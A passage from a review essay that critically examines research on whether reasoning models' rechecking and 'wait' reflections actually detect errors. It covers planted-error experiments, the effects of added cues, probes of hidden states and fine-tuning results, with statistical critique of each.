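A harmless change of approach appears to lower accuracy by 23.5 points. Lee and colleagues grouped traces by length, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a short correct trace and a short incorrect one may still come from questions of very different difficulty. They had 32 attempts at each question, so they could have compared correct and incorrect attempts at the same question.

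d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did make this kind of comparison, with a regression that holds the problem fixed. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the table shows the difference in accuracy between traces with and without shifts, in percentage points, before and after that adjustment. The adjusted figures also allow for the stage of training.

| Temperature | MATH-500, raw | MATH-500, same problem | Crosswords, raw | Crosswords, same clue |
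|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −23.6 | −0.4 | +28.2 | +0.3 |
| 0.05 | −18.6 | −0.3 | +25.4 | +0.2 |
| 0.3 | −23.0 | −1.1 | +16.3 | +0.1 |
| 0.7 | −11.8 | −6.2 | −4.5 | −3.1 |

At the three lower temperatures, the adjustment removed almost all of the difference, whether shifts had looked helpful or harmful. Shifts looked very helpful on crosswords mainly because they occurred on clues that the model tended to solve anyway. For the larger models, with all temperatures pooled, the adjustment reduced the difference on MATH-500 from 37.9 points to 8.3 (Qwen2.5-7B) and from 17.6 to 5.3 (Llama).

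The exact size of the remaining loss is uncertain. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro pooled the temperatures for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the adjusted loss on MATH-500 was 8.3 points, larger than at any of the four temperatures separately, which may be because the figures come from different versions of the calculation. The direction is more consistent, since the adjusted effect on MATH-500 was negative for all three models at every temperature.

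Second attempts at the same questions also point to question difficulty as a source of the errors. At temperature 0, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 45.1 points lower on traces with shifts than on its other traces. When the model answered the questions again, its accuracy was still 41.5 points lower on those where it had shifted the first time. If the shifts had caused most of the errors, a new attempt should have narrowed this gap considerably, unless the first attempt influenced the second. At temperature 0.7, the gap narrowed more, from 30.4 points to 19.7, though the second figure covers only about half of the traces.

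d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured a model's uncertainty as the entropy of its choice of each next token, averaged over the trace. Entropy is low when one token is much more likely than the rest. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a rise of one standard deviation in this average went with 42% lower odds of a shift on MATH-500 and twice the odds on crosswords. So shifts are not simply a response to uncertainty, at least by this measure.

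Among the highest-entropy fifth of MATH-500 traces, those with shifts were 7.4 percentage points less accurate than those without. Among the other four fifths, they were 22.9 points less accurate. The gap was smaller at high entropy partly because the model was right only about 20% of the time there and had less accuracy to lose. With the problem held fixed, the high-entropy gap was well within the range expected by chance. The crossword results are too unreliable to use here because one table shows traces with shifts as 10.5 points more accurate, while another shows them as 6.2 points less accurate, based on the same 83,200 traces.

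Comparing attempts at the same problem has the same weakness here as it did for R1-Zero, since some attempts go worse than others. Suppose the model hits a dead end in some attempts and would succeed in only 10% of them if it carried on. Changing approach raises this to 30%, while the other attempts succeed 60% of the time. Attempts with a change of approach then have a success rate 30 percentage points lower than the rest, even though changing approach tripled their chance of success.

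Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding when the trigger occurs. Dang and colleagues did this by training false or true answers into the model. Each comparison used the same questions and changed only the subject of the training statements, so neither hard problems nor failing attempts can explain the longer traces. Removing the question also keeps the problems the same, but it takes away more than the guess. Neither experiment counted flips, so they establish a cause of extra reflection but not how often that reflection overturns a right answer.

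### The gain of 8.41 points from an added cue

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro controlled the trigger in another way. After the model had answered, they queried it again with the same settings and an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Every question got a second pass, so the model's own doubts didn't determine which answers it reconsidered.

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 32.2% on its first pass to 40.6%, the reported gain of 8.41 points. This gain is measured over all 320,000 pairs of answers, whatever their entropy, although the paper's abstract links it to high entropy. The first-pass answers come from every stage of training and all four temperatures.

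The model changed 50,574 wrong answers to right ones and 23,500 right answers to wrong ones. These counts and its initial accuracy imply that it corrected about 23.3% of its wrong answers and lost about 22.8% of its right ones. Accuracy rose because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. A model with the same rates and an initial accuracy above about 51% would have become less accurate.

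| Model and task | First pass | Second pass | Useful flips | Harmful flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 32.2% | 40.6% | 50,574 | 23,500 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.7% | 10.2% | 5,380 | 5,004 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 0.02% | 0.04% | 100 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 55.1% | 61.1% | 2,156 | 1,309 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 44.2% | 40.0% | 27,106 | 36,439 |

Llama lost about 37% of its right answers and fixed about 22% of its wrong ones, which contradicts the claim that the cue reliably helps. On the crosswords, nearly equal numbers of answers flipped in each direction, as would happen if the model had simply answered again.

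Sampling a new answer alone can't explain the gain on MATH-500, but besides asking for a recheck, the cue tells the model to work step by step, which can improve a fresh answer even if the model detects no error. And since the model has only 750 tokens, a second pass may produce a usable answer where the first ran out of tokens. A second pass with no cue, or with only the instruction to work step by step, would separate these effects. The experimenters tried three other cues, but all three tell the model that its reasoning is or might be wrong.

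Accuracy does improve more when entropy is high. In a larger set of 464,000 pairs, it rose by 15.4 points (from 19.7% to 35.1%) in the fifth with the highest entropy and by 5.8 points (from 35.9% to 41.8%) in the rest. However, the high-entropy group had more wrong answers to fix. Its first attempts may also have gone unusually badly, in which case a second attempt would do better on average even without a cue. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro controlled for the problem and for whether the first answer was right, entropy no longer predicted second-pass accuracy in this set. Entropy did predict it in the smaller test of the three other cues, where an increase of one standard deviation was associated with 2.2 to 2.5 times the odds of a right second answer, but that test had only 500 pairs per cue.

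## Tests of whether rechecking detects errors

Most reasoning models' final answers are slightly more accurate than their first answers, and there are three accounts of what rechecking contributes. The detection account is that the model finds something wrong with its answer, such as a total that is too large, and changes the answer because of it. The habit account is that the model has learned from other traces to write "wait" at certain points, and that the check that follows mostly repeats the earlier work. The redraw account is that the model solves the problem again, and that the new answer is as likely to be right as any fresh attempt.

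| Account | Changes wrong answers more often than right ones to the same problem? | Recovers from a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | yes | possibly more often than a fresh attempt would succeed, since the model can keep the sound part of its work |
| Habit | no | rarely |
| Redraw | no | as often as a fresh attempt would succeed |

More than one explanation can be true of the same model. It might write "wait" as a learned habit and then sometimes detect a real mistake. Rechecking can also do worse than sampling a new answer from scratch, because the earlier text stays in the model's context and a wrong answer there can make later answers more likely to repeat it. This effect is called anchoring.

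Ordinary traces make it hard to distinguish these accounts, because researchers don't control when the model rechecks and its errors cluster on hard problems. Many researchers therefore insert an error at a known location and observe what the model does next.

### Wrong reasoning planted in the trace

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) began the model's reasoning trace with unhelpful text and let the model continue. (This is not the team that modelled repeated rounds of review.) The main tests used five distilled R1 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and programming questions.

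One problem is to find p(8) for a polynomial p of degree 5 with p(n) = n/(n² − 1) for n from 2 to 7. The answer is 3/56. An "incorrect" thought is an attempt at this problem that ends with p(8) = 1/9. A "misdirecting" thought is a solution to a slightly different problem, finding p(6) for a polynomial of degree 3. An "irrelevant" thought is an answer to an unrelated question, such as one about photosynthesis, and an "uninformative" thought is rambling text with no content.

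Yang and colleagues also measured accuracy without planted text, which provides the comparison needed to test the redraw account. In that condition, every model solved more than 70% of the questions on average. Accuracy fell when any of the four kinds of thought was planted, in the worst case by 92% of its original value. If the models had simply solved the problems again, their accuracy would not have fallen.

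Part of the loss may come from models that never rechecked. The incorrect thoughts were complete traces from a weaker model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and ended with a final answer, so the models would naturally stop there. To test this, Yang and colleagues added "But wait, let me think again." to the planted text. Accuracy rose by 15 to 34 percentage points for incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts, but still reached at most about half of what the same models achieved from a blank start. This is strong evidence of anchoring even when models are prompted to recheck, at least when the wrong text is long and looks finished. A general instruction to spot and correct mistakes had almost no effect.

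In a separate test, the models had to say whether a given thought was helpful. Most of them easily recognized uninformative and irrelevant thoughts, but they were much worse at recognizing incorrect ones, and worse at this than at solving the same questions. The models were told not to solve the question, which ruled out the most reliable way of checking. The result is still relevant to rechecking, because in many rechecks the model rereads its working without solving the problem again.

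The best evidence for the habit account comes from a small manual review. Yang and colleagues inserted the first tenth of an irrelevant thought into the 70-billion-parameter model's reasoning, then read 30 failures and 30 successes. In 28 of the failures, the model continued in the style of the wrong topic. In 29 of the failures, it reflected at least once, examining a step of the irrelevant reasoning but missing that it was answering the wrong question. It noticed that error in 16 of the successes.

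This kind of error is unusual, since a model working on polynomials is unlikely to start discussing photosynthesis unprompted. Larger models also handled it worse than smaller ones. After short irrelevant openings, the smallest model's accuracy was 1.3 times that of the largest. Yet larger models were better at recognizing such text when asked, so recognizing a bad thought on request is evidently a different skill from abandoning it partway through a trace.

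### One altered digit

A planted error can be as small as a single digit. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) took correct traces from R1 and changed the results at the ends of calculations, but not the steps. They then included the altered trace in prompts to several models, introducing it as "your previous thought".

In one example, R1 had to multiply 38,697,082 by 4,133,991. The correct product is 159,973,388,714,262, but the altered trace had 389 in place of 388. R1 redid the multiplication and reached the correct last step, 159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082, but then gave the altered total as the sum.

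Cui and colleagues used only problems that the model had already solved without interference, so a fresh attempt should usually have produced the right answer. They scored each response between 0.5 (the model resisted the altered digits) and 1 (it adopted them). On word problems with one altered digit, the scores imply that R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao adopted the wrong digit every time, OpenAI's o1 about a third of the time, and o3-mini never.

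When the prompt warned that the previous thought was wrong and should be ignored, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao still adopted the digit every time, and o3-mini now did so in half of the cases. There were only six word problems, so o3-mini's result changed by at most three answers. A stronger intervention was to start the model's reply with a statement that its previous thinking was incorrect. R1, o1 and o3-mini then resisted the digit on every word problem, but R1 did worse on long multiplications than it had without any warning.

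These results are further evidence of anchoring, but the situation was special because the altered trace came in the user's prompt, where a model may reasonably trust a 15-digit product. R1's last step in the example is harder to justify, because the correct working was available and the model still wrote down a different result.

### The same error from the model or from the user

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether a model's response to an error depends on who appears to have made it. He placed the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. The mistakes came from three sets: trivial questions with wrong answers (such as 1 + 1 = 3), GSM8K solutions with a planted reasoning error, and solutions in which a language model had made a real error.

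He defined a "blind spot" as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after the error in the model's own text}}{\text{accuracy after the same error from the user}}.$$

If a model reaches the right answer after 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own, its blind spot is 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without long reasoning. It was small in reasoning models, and sometimes negative.

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. The table shows the accuracy of several models and their reasoning counterparts, as a percentage averaged over the three sets. For Qwen3, the counterpart is the same model with its reasoning mode switched on.

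| Model | No cue | "Wait" added | Reasoning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (R1-0528) | 56.7 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| phi-4 (phi-4-reasoning-plus) | 32.5 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7 | 86.8 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 32.8 | 85.6 | 87.6 |

So these models could usually have reached the right answer, and mostly failed because they didn't start rechecking. Tsui concludes that they can correct errors but don't activate this ability. However, the figures don't show that the models detect errors once they start rechecking. Many of these problems are easy, so a model that ignored the planted error and solved the problem again would also be right most of the time. The same applies when the error is in the user's message.

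The easy problems and short errors probably also explain why one cue worked so much better here than in Yang and colleagues' experiment, where the models had to recover from a long, finished argument.

The models' own errors were much harder to catch. When Tsui presented a model's uncorrected errors as if they came from the user, the model caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. He regards this as a lower bound on the share of errors that the model had the knowledge to catch. The changed prompt also gives the model a new attempt, so some of these corrections could come from a redraw. Either way, recovery rates from planted errors shouldn't be used to estimate how often models correct their own mistakes.

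Reasoning models still showed some of the blind spot. On the trivial questions, R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached the right answer 90.6% of the time when the error was the user's, but only 46.2% of the time when the error was in its own text.

Tsui also looked for the cause inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. He recorded their internal activations at the error and computed the average difference between errors in the model's own text and errors in someone else's. He then subtracted that difference while the model processed an error in its own text. The model corrected more of its errors, and in most cases this also held for sets of errors other than the one used to compute the difference. In these models, whether a correction starts therefore depends partly on whose text the error appears to be in. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work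 through a different mechanism.

### Planted errors before any fine-tuning

The company Essential AI ran similar tests on base models in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025). It took 40 copies of OLMo-2, an open model, saved at different points in pre-training, and gave each copy six sets of questions with wrong reasoning attached, followed by "Wait,". The model overcame at least one planted error in 231 of the 240 combinations of copy and question set, and at least one error from its own earlier attempts in 154.

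The test required only one success in a planted-error set of 605 to 9,070 items, which is a very low bar. Any right answer counted as reflection, whether or not the model mentioned a mistake, so a model that just resampled its answers would pass easily. The paper later describes the result as self-correction in 64.2% of "task attempts" (154 of 240), but this figure is the share of combinations with at least one success.

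A comparison of three cues is more informative. After planted errors in school arithmetic, the experimenters added nothing, "Wait," or "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy was lowest with no cue and highest with the admission. For "Wait,", it closely followed

$$\text{accuracy} = e \cdot A + (1 - e) \cdot B,$$

where $e$ is how often the model went on to point out an error, $A$ is its accuracy after the explicit admission, and $B$ is its accuracy without a cue, counting only right answers that mention no error. If $e$ is 40%, $A$ is 70% and $B$ is 10%, accuracy is 34%. A model that points out an error by itself therefore does about as well as one whose text already admits to a mistake. On this task, what mattered was how often it pointed one out.

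But every trace in this test contained an error, so a model that wrote "I made a mistake" after every trace would get the best possible score. The main results of the other planted-error experiments have the same problem. They measure how often a model abandons wrong reasoning, but not how often it would abandon the same reasoning with the error removed. The difference between these two rates measures how well the model detects errors. Models that review a finished answer often give up right answers when the request implies a mistake, so the second rate may not be low.

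The results for the models' own errors fit the habit account better. On GSM8K, the amount of pre-training had a correlation of 0.75 with how often the model pointed out its errors, but only 0.26 with how often it reached the right answer. On TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, the two figures were 0.73 and 0.09. Expressions of doubt about wrong answers therefore increased more consistently with training than corrections did. However, every copy of the same size had failed these questions, so many of the errors may have been beyond the models' ability to correct.

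Wolf and colleagues tested whether a model can locate an error, as their theory requires. They gave Qwen-3-4B-Instruct chains of arithmetic and worked equations, each with one planted error, and asked for the earliest wrong step. The model sometimes named the right step and sometimes a later one. They graph the distribution of its answers without giving percentages, so the result supports little more than the claim that a model can sometimes locate early errors. They also told the model that there was an error, information that isn't available when a model rechecks its own work.

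### Reflection against a restart

The most direct way to test the redraw account is to interrupt a model at some point, have it reflect in some attempts and start again in others, and compare the results. Zeng, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Reflective Confidence*, came close to this with Qwen3-8B on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. (This is not the team that forced 40 rechecks in a row.)

The program monitors the model's confidence over a sliding window of recent tokens. It interrupts an attempt when confidence drops below a threshold set from a batch of warm-up traces. In one condition, it gives the model the problem and the partial trace, with instructions to criticize the reasoning and correct it. In another, it goes back to the last sentence and has the model continue from there. In a third, it discards the attempt, as the existing method DeepConf does. Finally, the program takes a vote among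 the attempts.

| After a drop in confidence | Interrupted attempts that end right | Problems solved by vote | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the attempt | | 22 of 30 | 15.6 million |
| Restart from the last sentence | 35.4% | 23 of 30 | 16.5 million |
| Reflect and continue | 65.8% | 25 of 30 | 18.0 million |

Reflection rescued nearly twice as many attempts as the restart, but this is not good evidence against the redraw account. A true redraw would start from the question alone. The restart went back only one sentence, so the model continued from almost all of the reasoning that had led it astray.

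Kang and colleagues' figures suggest how a true redraw might have done. In their test, Qwen3-8B solved 70.8% of its attempts at AIME 2025, slightly more than the 65.8% of interrupted attempts that reflection rescued. The interrupted attempts probably came from harder problems than average, where a fresh attempt would succeed less often, so reflection may still have done better than a redraw, but the experiment can't settle this. The reflecting model also used about 9% more tokens in total than the restarting one, and no condition let interrupted attempts simply continue. Some of the attempts counted as rescued would probably have ended right without any help.

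It is also unclear when the program interrupts the model, because the printed formula for confidence does not match its description. Zeng and colleagues define confidence as the average log-probability of the *k* most likely next tokens, and state that higher values mean more confidence. With *k* = 2, however, a model that gives its top two tokens 99% and 1% scores −2.31, while one that is evenly split between them scores −0.69, so the less certain model gets the higher score. The most likely explanation is that the paper omits a minus sign. If the program used the formula as printed, it interrupted the model where the model was most certain.

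The paper's printed example also doesn't clearly show a repaired error. In an AIME problem about placing chips on a 5 × 5 grid, the model reflects that every row and column must have one of two colors, then proposes to add up all the ways of choosing the colors, which gives 2⁵ × 2⁵ = 1,024. AIME answers can't exceed 999, so the corrected reasoning is still wrong unless the model excluded some of those choices later.

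### A sign of correctness inside the model

The tests so far look at what a model writes, but a model could also represent whether its answer is right without stating it. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such a representation in five distilled R1 models and QwQ-32B.

In one study, researchers split each reasoning trace into stretches at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had another model extract the answer in each stretch and mark it right or wrong. They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict whether the answer was right from the reasoning model's hidden state (the list of numbers it computes internally) at the last token of the stretch. In many cases the best probe was linear, meaning it used only a weighted sum of those numbers.

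The probes were evaluated by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic. According to the paper's text, every probe has an AUC above 0.7 and a calibration error below 0.1, but the tables include this 0.67 and calibration errors of up to 0.14.

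A probe might reach an AUC of 0.8 by detecting only how hard the question is, so the score alone doesn't show that the model knows when it is right. In the earlier redraw example, half the problems have a 90% chance of success and half have a 30% chance. A probe that distinguished only between these two halves, with no information about the answer, would have an AUC of 0.81. Differences in difficulty also make the keep rate exceed the fix rate in a model that checks nothing.

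Other results also fit this explanation. On MATH, the probe could partly predict whether an answer would be right from the first tenth of a stretch, long before the model had written the answer. The probe could be relying on the question's difficulty, which is available from the start, though Zhang and colleagues interpret the result as the model looking ahead. The probe's accuracy improved by about five points close to the answer, which suggests that it also picks up information about the answer itself. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would measure the contribution of that information separately.

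They also used the probe to stop the model early. On MATH, R1-Distill-Llama-8B stopped at the first answer the probe rated at least 90% likely to be right. Accuracy stayed at 88.6%, and the model wrote 19% fewer tokens. With a threshold of 85%, it wrote 24% fewer tokens and accuracy was 88.2%. With a threshold of 80%, accuracy was 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% when the model stopped after a fixed number of answers and used a similar number of tokens.

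Rechecking highly rated answers was therefore unnecessary on balance, and a simple program could predict which rechecks would be unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have information about whether their answers are correct but do not fully use it.

The model may not use a signal that a probe can read. A probe is a separate program trained on answers already marked right or wrong, and it can pick out any pattern in the hidden state that correlates with correctness, whether or not that pattern affects the model's choice of next word. The early-stopping experiment tests only whether the model uses the signal when deciding whether to stop. A model that ignores it then might still use it when deciding whether to keep an answer. Testing that would require measuring whether the model changes low-rated answers more often than high-rated answers to the same question.

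### Interventions on the checking itself

Researchers usually show that a model uses an internal component by disabling it and seeing what changes. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, using a model they had trained on the number game Countdown with R1's recipe. Disabling as few as three attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, stopped the model from verifying its answers. The researchers found similar components in the base model and in an R1 model.

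This is causal evidence of a checking mechanism, so habit alone can't explain rechecking in that model. But Countdown is among the easiest tasks to check, because the model only has to compare its result with the target given in the question. A counting argument comes with no such target, and these heads may do little to help recheck it.

Wolf and colleagues tried to measure what each self-correction contributes in longer traces. They cut a small distilled R1 model's traces on AIME 2025 at intervals and had the model finish many times from each cut to estimate its chance of success from that point. In traces that ended with the right answer, most self-corrections changed this chance only slightly, some reduced it, and a few raised it a lot.

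The result is less informative than it looks, because selecting successful traces makes rechecks look useful even in a model that detects no errors. Suppose the chance of success is 50% before a recheck, and the recheck raises it to 80% half the time and lowers it to 20% the other half. The average stays at 50%, as it must for any recheck, because the chance beforehand already accounts for everything the model might do next. But in four out of five traces that end in a correct answer, the recheck raised the chance to 80%, so the average among those traces rises from 50% to 68%.

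A fair test of rechecking compares two sets of continuations from the same point, one with the recheck and one without. Long and colleagues' suppression experiment came close to this, but it doesn't distinguish detecting an error from sampling a new answer, because suppressing a recheck prevents both.

### Training on repaired errors

If models learn to recheck from examples, training on more examples of repaired errors should improve their rechecking. Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They collected about 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had produced both a trace with at least one useful flip and a trace in which every answer was right. They built five training sets from the same problems, varying the share of traces with useful flips from 0% to 100%.

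| Traces with a repaired error | Llama, fix rate per step | Llama, accuracy | Qwen, fix rate per step | Qwen, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.050 | 26.9% | 0.041 | 44.1% |
| 25% | 0.059 | 26.2% | 0.046 | 44.8% |
| 50% | 0.058 | 27.3% | 0.045 | 43.1% |
| 75% | 0.050 | 25.6% | 0.043 | 44.4% |
| 100% | 0.053 | 26.6% | 0.036 | 44.1% |

The fix rate showed no trend in either model, and Qwen's was lowest after training only on traces with repairs. This is good evidence that imitating repairs at this scale doesn't teach a model to make them. It is also consistent with the habit account, in which a model learns to write text that looks like a recheck more easily than it learns to find and fix errors.

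The test's design has two weaknesses. Even the 100% set could consist mostly of rechecks that changed nothing, because a trace with a repaired error may contain only one incorrect-to-correct flip. The fix rate per step also counts every restatement of a wrong answer as a failed repair, which could hide a modest improvement. Kang and colleagues don't report whether the training affected how often the models changed right answers to wrong ones.

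Their other training experiment varied the amount of reflection. They cut correct traces after each stated answer, from the first to the sixth, and adjusted the number of questions so that every training set had 28 million tokens. The models trained on traces with six answers were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later reflection for only 0.3, although the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens after the first answer.

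Kang and colleagues suggest that longer traces show the model several ways to solve each problem, which helps it solve new ones. But the experiment was unlikely to improve error correction, because they kept only traces that stated the right answer more than six times and, by their description, had the right answer at every point where the trace was cut. The added text therefore consisted almost entirely of rechecks confirming an answer that was already right.

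Reinforcement learning also raised first-answer accuracy more than it raised the gain from later reflection. The increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points in a 32-billion-parameter model, and 7.7 and 0.1 points in a 7-billion-parameter model. Kang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly improves the first answer.

That is right about total accuracy, but a model with better first answers has fewer errors left to repair. If, for example, first-answer accuracy rises from 70% to 77.7% and the gain from reflection rises from 3.0 to 3.1 points, that gain grows from 10% to 13.9% of the wrong first answers. A nearly constant gain can therefore hide an improving fix rate, especially if the remaining errors are harder.

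Tsui reports what looks like the opposite result. He fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces, more than 98% of them not about mathematics, and its blind spot on his three sets shrank by 76%. The model got better at recovering from its own errors, so the blind spot didn't shrink merely because the model got worse at handling the user's. On the GSM8K set, its blind spot was 97.1% before training, so it recovered from at most 2.9% of the errors in its own text, compared with 36.3% afterwards. On the trivial questions, the rate rose from at most 17.1% to 61.9%.

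The two results are compatible because the starting points differ. Tsui's model hardly ever rechecked its own text before it was trained on the traces, and the training taught it to do so. All of Kang and colleagues' training sets, including the one without repairs, consisted of long traces with rechecks, so every model they compared had already learned to recheck. Together, the experiments suggest that imitation teaches a model to recheck but does little to improve how well it detects errors. Tsui's traces were mostly about other subjects, which also suggests that the model learned a general habit of rechecking.

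Rechecking out of habit can still be useful. If a model that never rechecks starts redoing its answers after obvious mistakes, it will recover from many of them. But it may also redo correct answers, and Tsui's tests can't measure that risk because they include no correct answers.

Training with rewards may teach error detection better than imitation does. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded a model for its second answer, review began to raise its accuracy on MATH instead of lowering it, mostly because the model kept more of its right answers. Detection requires, in part, keeping right answers while changing wrong ones, so this result is better evidence of learned detection than a higher fix rate alone would be. However, the result comes from a second pass over a finished answer, and Kang and colleagues' models were not rewarded for improving on their previous answers.
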